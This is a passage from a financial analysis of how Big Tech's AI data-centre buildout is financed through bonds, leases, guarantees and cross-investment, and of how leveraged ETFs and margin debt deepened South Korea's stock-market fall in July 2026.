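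The total is rough. It combines orders due within months with 30-year leases, and includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer devices. It also omits existing debt and leases already under way, and the figures for Microsoft's orders date from June, as the Chinese technology site ITHome noted. Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion covered only four companies, leaving out Oracle.

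The growth in leases is easier to track. In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that the same five companies had signed but not yet begun, according to a March article in Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's October figure was about twice as high.

A commitment differs from a debt because the company gets something for its money, such as chips, electricity or the use of a building. The difference matters less in a slump, because the payments are due whether or not customers want the computing power. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) points out that companies could renegotiate some of these contracts. That would help the hyperscalers, but their suppliers would have to find other buyers.

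### Five forms of borrowing

Insurers, pension funds and bond funds that buy an AI company's bonds are lending to the company as a whole. They usually have no claim on any particular data centre and rely on all of the company's income, including income from businesses that have little to do with AI. If demand for AI disappoints, shareholders bear the loss first. Bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company fails, but the price of their bonds can fall well before that.

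The five hyperscalers issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020. Alphabet raised $56.2 billion from new debt in the first half of 2026 and sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. Meta raised $55 billion of debt in about six months, according to a May 2026 press summary by Index.vn. By early September, hyperscalers accounted for 19% of the year's bonds issued by nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings, according to Morgan Stanley.

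Investors demand much higher yields from some of these companies than from others. Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded 6.9% in September, about two percentage points more than ten-year Treasuries yielded in early November. Its 30-year bonds yielded 7.9%.

A developer borrows to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it on a long lease. The developer's lenders, often banks or credit funds, have a claim on the building and the rent. During the lease, the hyperscaler bears most of the risk of weak demand because it owes rent even on space it doesn't use. When the lease ends, that risk passes to the developer and its lenders.

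A company can commit to large lease payments years before they appear among its debts, because the liability goes onto the balance sheet only when the lease begins, according to BTW Media. Meta's $279 billion of leases will begin between 2026 and 2036 and run for up to 30 years, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). Meta signed about $68 billion more in July 2026.

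Accounting choices also affect how a lease is reported once it has begun. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life, commonly 75% or more, is a finance lease, which resembles buying the building on credit. A shorter one is usually an operating lease. Microsoft extended its estimate of a data centre's life from 15 years to 25. This cut the share of that life covered by a 15-year lease from 100% to 60%, so many of Microsoft's leases became operating leases. Morgan Stanley's analysts pointed out that Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending but not operating leases. The change makes its spending look lower and its free cash flow higher, although it owes the same rent. Microsoft also had more leases waiting to begin than any other hyperscaler, so its positive cash flow is less reassuring than it looks.

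A hyperscaler and an investment firm can set up a separate company to own a single data centre. This project company borrows from bond investors or credit funds, builds the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. The building and the lease secure the debt. If the rent stops, the project company's owners lose their money first and its lenders next, unless the hyperscaler has promised to cover the loss.

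In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a $27 billion joint venture of this kind for a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, so it can leave early. To reassure lenders, Meta guaranteed part of the data centre's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the property is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must make a capped payment. Meta therefore keeps much of the risk, even though it doesn't record the venture's debt as its own.

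**Loans secured on chips.** CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as security. If a borrower can't repay such a loan, the lenders can seize and sell the chips. But chips lose value much faster than buildings do, because newer models do the same work more cheaply. A slump in AI demand would also put many used chips on the market at once. The borrower's owners take the first loss, and the lenders lose whatever the sale of the chips doesn't cover.

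Nvidia and Broadcom have announced an arrangement in which a separate company sells bonds, buys the chips and rents them to AI developers that have no credit rating. If a developer stops paying and the used chips sell for too little to repay the bonds, the chipmaker covers the bondholders' loss. This protects the bondholders as long as the chipmaker is financially healthy, but the chipmaker would have to pay while its sales of new chips were falling.

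**Private credit.** Credit funds lend to developers, specialist cloud companies and project companies, usually against data centres, chips or rental contracts. Much of their money comes from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals, who bear the losses when a loan is not repaid. A hyperscaler's promise to rent a building lets the project company borrow more cheaply from these funds. The lender then relies on the hyperscaler's credit as well as the project, and may have trouble recovering its money if the hyperscaler leaves at the end of a short lease.

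Customers can also act as lenders. Oracle received $4.6 billion from customers in one quarter to help pay for equipment, more than a year before it would supply the service. It has to record interest on that money, much as it would on a loan.

### How Alphabet backs other companies' leases

In August 2025, a young cloud company called Fluidstack agreed to rent data-centre capacity for ten years from TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company. TeraWulf needed to borrow for the construction, and lenders had little reason to trust Fluidstack to pay rent for a decade. Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, therefore promised to cover up to $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease payments. It raised the limit to about $3.2 billion a few days later, when the project grew. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

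Alphabet's quarterly report for April to June 2026 sets out how it treats such promises, which it calls backstops:

1. A tenant signs a long data-centre lease, and Alphabet agrees to make certain payments if the tenant defaults. The backstops have up to 15 years left to run.
2. With Alphabet's promise behind the rent, the data centre's owner can borrow more, or at a lower interest rate.
3. Alphabet keeps the owner's debt off its own balance sheet. It reasons that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the data-centre company's results.
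4. Alphabet records the promise at its estimated value, based partly on how likely the tenant is to default, instead of at the largest amount it might have to pay.
5. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the space itself, or rent it to someone else. In some cases it can also pay a fee to end its obligation.

Alphabet's maximum possible payment under these promises was $43.8 billion at the end of June, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. It recorded a liability of $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum. This is reasonable if defaults are rare and unrelated, since Alphabet could usually use the space or find another tenant. But a slump in AI could make many tenants default together, when Alphabet had too much computing capacity of its own and rents were falling, and the liability would then rise quickly.

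Alphabet could still afford the $43.8 billion loss, which is about as much as its operations brought in during the third quarter. Payments would be spread over years, and at the end of June the company held more than $160 billion in cash and securities, not counting its SpaceX shares. The greater danger is that a similar promise comes from a weaker company, or covers too little of the rent to protect the lenders.

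### How cross-investment works

Cross-investment, or circular financing, can let the same money support the accounts of two companies. In testimony to the US Congress, Ramzanali defined it more narrowly as a supplier investing in unprofitable customers.

A cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI developer, which values the developer at $100 billion. The developer commits to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's services over the next two years. Providing those services costs the cloud company $3 billion a year. After two years, new investors buy a few shares in the developer at a price that values it at $150 billion, so the cloud company's stake is worth $15 billion. Ignoring taxes, the cloud company's accounts for the two years contain the following.

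| | Effect on reported profit | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the stake | None | −$10 billion |
| Sales to the developer | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Cost of providing the service | −$6 billion | −$6 billion |
| Rise in the value of the stake | +$5 billion | None |
| Total | +$9 billion | −$6 billion |

Buying the stake doesn't reduce the cloud company's profit, because it has exchanged cash for an asset of the same value. When the $10 billion comes back as payment for computing, the cloud company counts it as revenue. Neither company has broken any rules, and the cloud company really has supplied $10 billion of computing.

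The arrangement can also raise both companies' valuations. The cloud company earns an extra $2 billion a year from the service, and if investors expect that to last and pay 20 times earnings, its market value rises by $40 billion. The developer can tell new investors that it has secured computing power and a large company's backing, which may help it sell shares at a higher price. If outside customers pay the developer enough to cover its cloud bill, the $10 billion was an ordinary, successful investment. Otherwise, the developer needs money from new investors to keep paying the bill.

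Suppose the developer then brings in less from customers than expected, fails to attract new investors and cuts its cloud spending from $5 billion a year to $1 billion. The data centre still costs $3 billion a year to run, so the cloud company's $2 billion profit on the service becomes a $2 billion loss. If the developer's valuation falls to $50 billion, the cloud company also has to write down its stake by $10 billion. With a lower share price and less cash, it is less able to rescue the developer or invest in other AI developers, whose investors then have reason to worry too. Debt makes this worse, because the cloud company still has to repay any money it borrowed to build the data centre.

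### The actual arrangements

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about five times OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2026.

OpenAI's past payments to Microsoft are more reassuring, because Microsoft's own money can't have covered them all. OpenAI has spent more than $23 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, while Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. At least $10 billion must have come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

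**Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.** On 18 November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The data centres in the deal use Nvidia's chips, so part of Anthropic's payments to Microsoft would become revenue for Nvidia. The two investments would cover at most half of Anthropic's purchase commitment, so it had to find the rest elsewhere.

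Alphabet sells cloud services to Anthropic and owns part of it. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet had also promised a further $20 billion to an unnamed private company, probably Anthropic, in stages up to 2030 if the company met certain operational and financial targets. Alphabet's future funding commitments to companies of this kind, including some renewable-energy businesses, rose from $1.1 billion to $21.9 billion in six months. This increase directly supports Bailey's statement that cross-investment was growing.

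These stakes can affect reported profit more than the business does. Alphabet's profit of $112 billion in the second quarter was a record for any company, but 69% of it came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Its shares still fell by nearly 7% after the results, so investors apparently looked past those gains. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, large swings in their price can move the profits of the companies that own them.

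Tech Policy Press describes the exchange of investment for cloud orders as a financial loop that feeds an AI bubble. These three cases only partly support that description, because the developers have also brought in large sums from elsewhere. The cloud companies' reliance on so few customers is a stronger concern. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in cloud orders at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to IEEE ComSoc. Neither could pay for its share of those orders from current revenue, so the cloud companies' future sales depend on both developers growing very quickly or continuing to raise money.

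### Can the borrowers afford it?

The largest borrowers are among the most profitable companies in the world. Microsoft made almost $134 billion in its latest financial year, and its operations brought in nearly $183 billion in cash. Meta expects a higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025. The hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets, less than the $1 trillion or so in cash that Morgan Stanley expected their operations to bring in during 2027. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, most of them could cut back on new construction and repay their lenders with income from advertising, software and other businesses.

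Their commitments, however, are much larger than their recorded debts. Bloomberg's total equals about three years of that expected cash flow. The payments will stretch over decades, and the companies will get useful buildings and equipment in return, so even a severe slump would be unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft. But a slump could leave them paying for data centres they didn't need. Meta may have the hardest time using spare capacity, since it has no established cloud business that could rent it out.

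Profitability is much less reassuring for Oracle, the first large technology company to spend more on AI data centres than it took in. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until 2028, and it also had $261 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have no advertising or office-software business to fall back on. OpenAI and other developers need investors' money to meet their commitments. A project company may have only one data centre and one tenant.

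Supporters of cross-investment can also point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers have lent to car buyers for more than a century, often successfully. Buyers usually repay the loans from wages that don't depend on the car industry, and if they stop paying, the lender can sell the car in a large second-hand market. The closest parallel to AI, however, is Lucent, a telephone-equipment maker that by late 2000 had committed about $8 billion in finance to its customers, many of them young telecom companies. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt the following year, Lucent lost money on its loans and also lost future sales.

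AI developers are more like Winstar than like car buyers, because their ability to pay and the resale price of the chips both depend on demand for AI. Ramzanali put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 90%, so if Nvidia guarantees the value of used chips, each better chip it releases makes that guarantee more expensive. But Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, so it could absorb losses that would have ruined a weaker supplier.

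Fast revenue growth is the best argument for continuing to build. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Alphabet had $513.9 billion of cloud orders at the end of June and expected to turn about half of its total backlog into revenue within two years. In July, *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found that the hyperscalers were beginning to show returns on their AI investments. These results weaken the claim, made in a January 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the investment appeared to far exceed realistic near-term demand.

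But revenue at a cloud company can grow while its customers lose money. Google Cloud's margin is good evidence that Alphabet can sell computing at a profit, but not that AI developers can earn enough from that computing to keep buying it. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn matters because Oracle, Microsoft and others are building computing capacity on the expectation that OpenAI's revenue will grow.

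Growth at Google does not protect a developer whose data centre has a different tenant. The most exposed borrowers have already raised money against another company's future orders. Morgan Stanley's analysts noted that suppliers and developers can borrow against a hyperscaler's commitments before the hyperscaler has paid anything. If the hyperscaler later renegotiates, it saves cash, but the supplier or developer still owes its lenders the full amount.

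## Investors' borrowing and the South Korean fall of July 2026

Many of the people and funds that own AI shares bought them with borrowed money, and a fall in prices can force them to sell long before any AI company misses a payment on its own debt. The clearest recent example is South Korea, where the main share index, the KOSPI, lost about 40% between 19 June and 30 July 2026 and then rose 18% in a day.

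### Who borrows to buy shares

Individual investors usually borrow from a broker, which holds their shares as security. US investors owed $1.48 trillion on these margin loans in September 2026, 31.4% more than a year earlier but 1.5% less than at the June peak, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026). The S&P 500 rose by only about 19% in the year to the end of August, so investors were borrowing more against each dollar of shares. Margin debt had grown faster in the summer. In mid-August, Wong and Mulvey (2026) reported in *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* that the total was 50% higher than a year earlier.

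South Korean investors owed their brokers 39.4 trillion won, about $26 billion, at the end of May, according to Bank of Korea figures cited by Kim (2026) in *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year*. The headline is misleading because the balance had grown by about 40% since January. That increase, 11.2 trillion won, was between four and five times the increase in the same months of 2025.

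Hedge funds borrow from the banks that hold their securities, or get the same exposure through derivatives. In May the Federal Reserve (2026) found that hedge funds' leverage was close to its highest ever and concentrated in a few large funds. That leverage supports positions in government bonds and interest-rate derivatives as well as shares, so it doesn't measure how much the funds had borrowed to buy shares in AI companies.

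A fund can follow a momentum strategy without borrowing. It might rank shares by their return over the past year, buy those at the top and repeat the ranking every month. When those shares fall, they drop down the ranking, and every fund with a similar rule sells them. If a fund has also borrowed, a margin call can force it to sell before the next ranking.

Funds don't have to declare that they follow momentum, so the money in these strategies is hard to count, and MSCI looked for signs of crowding instead. At the end of June, its crowding measure for shares that move more than the market was 1.5 standard deviations above normal, which is high but not extreme. AI hardware shares had gained about 106% in 2026 by 22 June, then lost 20% in five weeks. Software application shares, which had lagged, gained 11% over the same five weeks. Momentum funds selling their winners could explain this pattern,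 but so could investors' doubts that spending on hardware could last.

Leveraged ETFs are the easiest group to measure. Those in South Korea held 35.4 trillion won at the end of May, nearly three times as much as in January. That was about a tenth of the $230 billion that Glow counted worldwide two months later, although South Korea's share of the world's stock market is far smaller than a tenth.

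### The daily trade of a leveraged ETF

Suppose a fund has assets A and promises L times the daily return of a share. It needs exposure of L × A, which it usually gets partly through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the fund the share's return. If the share returns r in a day, that exposure becomes L × A × (1 + r), while the fund's assets become A × (1 + L × r). To deliver L times the next day's return, the fund now needs exposure of L × A × (1 + L × r). It must trade the difference:

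trade = L × (L − 1) × r × A

A twofold leveraged fund with $10 billion of assets starts with $20 billion of exposure. After a 10% fall, it has $18 billion of exposure and $8 billion of assets, so it has to sell $2 billion to bring its exposure down to $16 billion, twice its assets. After a 10% rise, it would have to buy $2 billion. Minder Cheng and Ananth Madhavan set out this result in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (2009).

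| Daily multiple promised | L × (L − 1) | Sale by a $10 billion fund after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | $0.75 billion |
| 2 | 2 | $2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | $6 billion |
| −1 | 2 | $2 billion |
| −2 | 6 | $6 billion |

Inverse funds, which have negative multiples, gain when the share falls. They also have to sell after a fall, so their sales add to those of funds that bet on a rise. Threefold funds trade three times as much as twofold funds of the same size.

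Leveraged funds buy high and sell low, which costs their holders money. If a share falls 10% one day and fully recovers the next, a fund that doubles the share's daily return ends up 2.2% down.

The formula fits the estimates well. South Korea's leveraged funds on the chipmaker SK hynix held 8.7 trillion won at the start of 19 June 2026, and the share rose 2.9% that day. The formula gives purchases of about 505 billion won. The Korea Capital Market Institute estimated 530 billion, split almost evenly between shares and futures (Park, 2026, *Retail Investors Pour 8 Trillion Won into Semiconductor 2x ETFs*). Nomura estimated that leveraged funds worldwide traded $10 billion for every 1% move in June (Seong, 2026, *KOSPI ETF Turmoil Catches Wall Street’s Attention*, citing Bloomberg). On assets of $250 billion, that implies an average L × (L − 1) of 4, between the values for twofold and threefold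 funds.

### How forced sales lead to more forced sales

Similar arithmetic applies to an investor with a margin loan. If they hold shares worth 100, with 25 of their own money and 75 borrowed, their leverage is 4. If the shares fall to 95, the investor has 20 left, and leverage rises to 4.75. To bring it back to 4, they can hold only 80, so a 5% fall in price forces them to sell shares worth 15% of the original holding.

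US brokers must demand more money or collateral when a customer's equity falls below 25% of the position's value, the level in this example. Few investors start that close to the limit, because US rules let them borrow at most half the purchase price. Someone who borrows half gets no margin call under the 25% rule until the shares have fallen by a third. Margin loans can therefore cause little selling in an ordinary correction but heavy selling in a deep one, whereas leveraged ETFs buy or sell every day.

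The damage depends on how far the forced sales move the price. Suppose that each 1% fall sets off sales that lower the price by a further m%. Those sales set off more, and the total fall is

total fall = first fall / (1 − m/100 per 1/100), or simply first fall / (1 − m)

so with m at 0.2, a 5% fall becomes 6.25%, and with m at 0.5 it becomes 10%. If m reaches 1, the selling feeds itself until someone with spare cash decides to buy.

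Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen explained in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) that m can rise when prices fall because lenders see larger price swings and ask for more collateral. If the lender in the example raises its requirement from 25% to 30%, an investor with 25 of their own money can hold only 83 and has to sell 17, even if the price hasn't moved. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010) that US investment banks had borrowed more as their assets grew and less as they shrank. Shin was governor of the Bank of Korea in 2026, when South Korean investors went through something similar.

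### The launch of the twofold funds

South Korea's regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), said in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) that it allowed leveraged ETFs on single shares because Koreans were already buying them in Hong Kong, where it thought investors had weaker protection. On 27 May, 14 double-leveraged funds and two inverse funds began trading, according to AMRO, which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia. All tracked either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, which both make memory chips used in AI data centres.

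The two companies' share of the KOSPI's value had already risen from 36.1% at the end of 2025 to 55.3% on 24 June, according to Financial News' *Will the Samsung Electronics-SK hynix leveraged ETF be pushed out?* (2026). Prices had also been swinging widely for months.

By 19 June, individuals had bought a net 8.2 trillion won of the leveraged funds, which then held about 14.4 trillion won. Much of the funds' growth came from rising share prices. The SK hynix funds gained 4.31 trillion won in nine days, about 3.6 trillion of which Park attributes to higher prices rather than new money. This growth made the funds more dangerous because the amount they must sell after a fall is proportional to their assets.

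Signs of strain appeared in early June. On 8 June, SK hynix fell 7.68%, yet a leveraged fund tracking it closed up 49.7%, as Korea Economic Daily's *SK Hynix Drops 7.68%, but Leveraged ETF Closes Up 49.7%* reported. Dealers had quoted few prices in the closing auction, and buyers willing to pay any price pushed the fund far above the value of its holdings. The next day, an index of expected volatility closed at 91.23, higher than at any time in the 2008 financial crisis, according to Asia Economy's *Extreme Stock Market Volatility... Single-Stock Leverage ETFs Act as a Catalyst*.

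### The falls of June and July

The KOSPI reached a record of 9,385.59 on 19 June. On 23 June it lost 9.99%, and both big chipmakers fell by more than 12%. Financial News' *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling* (2026) called it the biggest drop on record, which is true in points. It was the fifth largest in percentage terms, according to Asia Economy's *'Black Tuesday'*, and the largest was a 12.06% fall on 4 March, before the new funds existed.

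Market participants blamed the fall on weak US technology shares, worries about AI profits and MSCI's decision not to consider South Korea for its group of developed markets. SK hynix recovered and reached its highest price two days later.

The longer decline came in July, as investors in the United States began to doubt that technology companies could keep up their spending on AI. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, fell 21% that month, its worst month since October 2008. Vlastelica (2026) adds in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* that cheaper open models had raised doubts about how much computing power customers would need.

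South Korea's worst days came at the end of July, when the KOSPI lost about 17% in the three sessions from 28 to 30 July, closing at 5,593.56. On one late-July day when Samsung and SK hynix both fell about 10%, the main Japanese and Taiwanese indices lost more than 4%, according to Outlook Business. The Korean exchange halted trading four times in July, after four halts earlier in the year, the last on 23 June. Some reports do not distinguish between the two sets of halts.

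On 31 July, the KOSPI rose 17.9%. Lee and Cha (2026) report in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* that individual investors, who had bought about 78 trillion won of KOSPI shares in May and June, sold a record amount that day. Leveraged funds had to buy, because the rule that makes them sell after a fall also makes them buy after a rise. The index still ended the month 22% lower.

Some foreign funds also had to sell. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner that had bet heavily on AI companies, sold billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls. One of its investments, the memory-chip maker Sandisk, rose 858% in the first half of the year, then lost almost half its value in July. Bailey described this kind of forced selling in August, but one concentrated fund's losses don't show how common it was.

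Citi estimated that Korean retail investors lost about $38.7 billion on single-stock leveraged ETFs in a month, according to The Korea Times' *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (2026). But the funds listed in South Korea never held more than 17.6 trillion won, about $12 billion, as *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026) reported. Citi's figure can only be right if it includes large losses on funds listed abroad. The biggest of those, a Hong Kong fund tied to SK hynix, briefly held $17 billion.

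### South Korea's curbs

On 16 July the FSC suspended new listings of single-stock leveraged funds and banned advertising for existing ones. It also announced that buyers would need 30 million won in cash in their accounts, up from 10 million won that could partly be in securities. A week later it brought the new deposit rule forward to 31 July (FSC, 2026). From 19 August, new investors also had to take three hours of lessons and practise trading with pretend money on at least five days, according to the FSC's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). The deposit, lessons and practice are also required for funds listed abroad, so investors can't avoid them by going back to funds listed in Hong Kong.

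Trading in the funds fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August. Moneycontrol (2026) reported in *लेवरेज्ड ETF के लिए कोर्स करना जरूरी* that investors withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August, and that by the end of the month the funds were heading for their first monthly outflow. Interest also faded abroad. Lee (2026) reported in *US asset managers retreat from Korea-linked leveraged ETFs* that a US company decided in October to close two funds on SK hynix that together held just over $2 million. SK hynix shares were then 58% below their June peak.

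The collapse in trading is a poor measure of whether the curbs made the market safer, because the amount a leveraged fund must trade each day depends on its assets, not on how often investors buy and sell the fund. The Korean funds still had 9.92 trillion won in assets in late July, so withdrawals of 1.4 trillion won would have reduced the amount they had to trade by only about 14%.

On 29 July, fund managers agreed to spread their rebalancing trades through the day and after the close, according to Asia Economy's *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage*. This allows more time to find buyers but doesn't reduce the total amount traded.

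The government also sought the power to lower the funds' leverage in turbulent markets, as Hong Kong can. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 would cut the funds' daily trade by more than 60%, but the change would require a large sale. A twofold fund with $10 billion would have to reduce its exposure from $20 billion to $15 billion, selling as much as it would after a 25% fall in the share. Regulators would therefore do better to lower leverage while markets are calm or rising than during a fall.

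### How much of the fall did the funds cause?

In the sell-off of 23 June, the SK hynix funds would have had to sell about 2.3 trillion won and the Samsung funds about 1.3 trillion, or 3.6 trillion in total, if they were as large as on 19 June. If they again split their trades evenly between shares and futures, about 1.8 trillion of that would have been shares. Institutions and foreign investors together sold a net 8.7 trillion won of shares that day, according to Financial News (2026), and individuals bought nearly all of it. By this rough estimate, the funds' share sales were equal to about a fifth of that net selling. The proportion would be closer to two-fifths if traders who profit from gaps between futures and share prices passed all the futures selling on to the share market.

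The timing suggests that leveraged funds played a smaller role. The KOSPI was already down 8.07% when the exchange halted trading in the afternoon, and it closed down 9.99%. Leveraged funds did most of their rebalancing near the close, so their trades can explain little more than the last two percentage points of the fall, unless other traders sold earlier in anticipation of them. AMRO considers this possible because anyone can work out the direction of the funds' trades in advance.

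Foreign selling is hard to separate from the funds' selling. On 23 June, institutions in South Korea sold 4.5 trillion won of shares and foreigners sold 4.1 trillion. Some of the foreign sales may have come from banks that supplied swaps to the Hong Kong funds and reduced their own holdings as the funds cut exposure. If the largest Hong Kong fund had $17 billion that day, it needed to cut about $4.2 billion, or more than 6 trillion won. That is more than net foreign selling, so the fund must have been smaller, or the banks hedged partly in other markets, or other foreigners were buying.

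There is less evidence that margin calls were a main cause. The Bank of Korea found that days when share prices fell by at least 5% were only weakly correlated with forced sales of investors' unpaid purchases (0.16, ignoring the sign, where 1 is a perfect match) and with money leaving leveraged ETFs (0.32). However, it published these figures in June, before July's much longer decline had used up investors' spare collateral.

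Doubts about AI spending explain more of the South Korean fall in July 2026 than investors' borrowing does, because chipmakers' shares fell about as much in other countries. The figures below for the Korean market come from Lee and Cha, and the rest come from Vlastelica.

| | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| KOSPI | −22% |
| Samsung Electronics | −21% |
| SK hynix | −35% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −21% |
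| Micron | −29% |
| Intel | −35% |
| TSMC (US-traded shares) | −15% |

If the Korean funds had been the main cause, Samsung and SK hynix should have fallen much further than comparable companies elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because leveraged funds also track US chipmakers, and a fall in Seoul can lower prices in New York.

The Korea Capital Market Institute reached a similar view of the weeks before the crash. SK hynix's volatility rose from 90% to 101% after the funds launched, but Micron's rose more, from 85% to 126%. The funds' share trades averaged only 1.6% of daily trading in Samsung and 2.1% in SK hynix. Individuals also tended to buy the funds when prices fell, which offset some of the selling. The institute's data end on 19 June, so they cover a rising market, in which buyers are easier to find.

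Even a small part of the day's trading can matter if it all arrives at once. On days when SK hynix moved by more than 10%, the closing auction accounted for 6.6% of trading before the funds launched and 9.1% afterward. For Samsung, the proportion rose from 5.3% to 8.9%. DB Securities calculated these figures, which appear in Financial News' *The Appropriate Size of Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs Is 550 Billion Won* (2026). The 550 billion won in the headline is probably ten times too low, because it assumes that investors trade 1.43 trillion won of SK hynix shares a day, while the institute's estimates imply many times more. Correcting for that gives a safe size of about 5 trillion won, which the funds had still far exceeded.

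Yeom Dong-chan of Korea Investment & Securities objects that the KOSPI had lately swung more in the morning than in the afternoon, when the funds do most of their trading (Kim, 2026, *Can we steady the KOSPI rocked by the ‘30 million won barrier’?*). The argument is a good one, but DB Securities found that heavy orders at the close could make the next day's opening price jump the other way, so some of the morning swings may have been delayed effects of the funds' trades. Kim also puts the funds at roughly 60% of the two companies' market value, which can't be right. AMRO's figure is below 1%, and the funds' known assets are consistent with that.

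Earlier research supports a real but limited effect of leveraged ETFs on volatility. In a study of broader Korean funds from 2020, the Bank of Korea found that index volatility increased as leveraged ETFs grew (Kim, *The Bank of Korea Says "Leverage ETFs Increased Stock Index Volatility"*). In June 2026 the bank still expected the new single-stock funds to have little effect on the market, but within weeks it was warning about them.

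The market also stayed volatile after trading in leveraged funds began to collapse, and the KOSPI fell 5.1% on 3 August. Most likely, doubts about AI spending started July's fall, the Korean market's heavy concentration in two chipmakers dragged down the whole index, and leveraged funds made the worst days worse. Eric Balchunas, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg, made much the same point, writing that investors everywhere had wanted memory-chip shares at once because of AI.

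### Large losses without a financial crisis

South Korea's 40% fall in six weeks did not lead to a banking crisis. In August, Fitch Ratings found no evidence of material credit losses or funding stress and considered the risks to brokers from margin loans to be contained, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul authorities tighten leveraged-ETF rules; Fitch sees limited spillover to broader economy* (2026).

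Leveraged ETFs may have helped contain the losses, even though they deepened the fall. Investors in these funds can lose only the money they put in, because the fund does the borrowing. The fund cuts its exposure after each daily fall, which protects its lenders but adds to the pressure on prices. An investor with a margin loan can end up owing more than the shares are worth, and the broker loses money if the investor can't pay the difference.

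Households' borrowing to buy shares was also small compared with their other debts. The Bank of Korea worried that some of May's 6.9 trillion won increase in bank loans to households had gone into shares, while Fitch saw no material rise in bank borrowing for that purpose. They could both be right, because even the full increase was small relative to the 1,993 trillion won that households owed in total.

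The South Korean economy grew by 3.8% over the year to the first half of 2026, helped by the same chip exports that had lifted its shares. That growth came before the July losses, so it does not rule out harm from them, but it does mean that banks and employers were in good condition when shares began to fall. The episode supports Bailey's claim that leverage can intensify a decline. It also shows that such a decline does not have to become a financial crisis.

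### Could the same thing happen in the United States?

The US market is much less concentrated than South Korea's. Two companies made up more than half of the KOSPI, whereas the five largest made up about 30% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. AMRO expects leveraged funds on a broad index to have little effect because they spread their trades over many shares. US regulators also effectively limit new leveraged ETFs to twofold exposure, so new funds avoid the much larger trades that threefold funds need.

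Individual chipmakers are more exposed than the index. Most of the money in the world's roughly 800 leveraged funds that bet on rising prices had gone into a few AI shares, especially four memory-chip companies, according to Bloomberg's analysis. AMRO put daily rebalancing by US leveraged ETFs at about $50 billion, four times as much as in early 2026. Nomura estimated worldwide rebalancing at $10 billion for each 1% move, so AMRO's figure probably describes days when the shares held by the funds moved by 5% or more. Such days were common for chip shares in July, when the semiconductor index rose or fell by at least 4% on nearly half the trading days.

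Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou of JPMorgan expects leveraged ETFs to keep adding to swings in technology shares because so much of their money is in AI. Chris Murphy of Susquehanna, a trading firm, is less worried because the funds are transparent and investors understand their risks fairly well. Transparency helps other traders prepare, but they may do so by selling before the funds do.

An American precedent partly supports Murphy. On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4%, and a product designed to profit from calm markets lost more than 90% of its value because its rules forced it to trade in the same direction as everyone else. The wider market recovered within months, and no financial crisis followed.

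Margin loans may be the larger danger in the United States. They equal about 2% of the value of US shares, compared with less than 1% in South Korea, although the American figure includes some lending to hedge funds and other professionals. A borrower who owns a mix of shares and borrowed up to the 50% limit would get a margin call only after those shares fell by about a third, much more than the US market had lost by December. Borrowers who had put everything into Intel or Sandisk reached that point in July.

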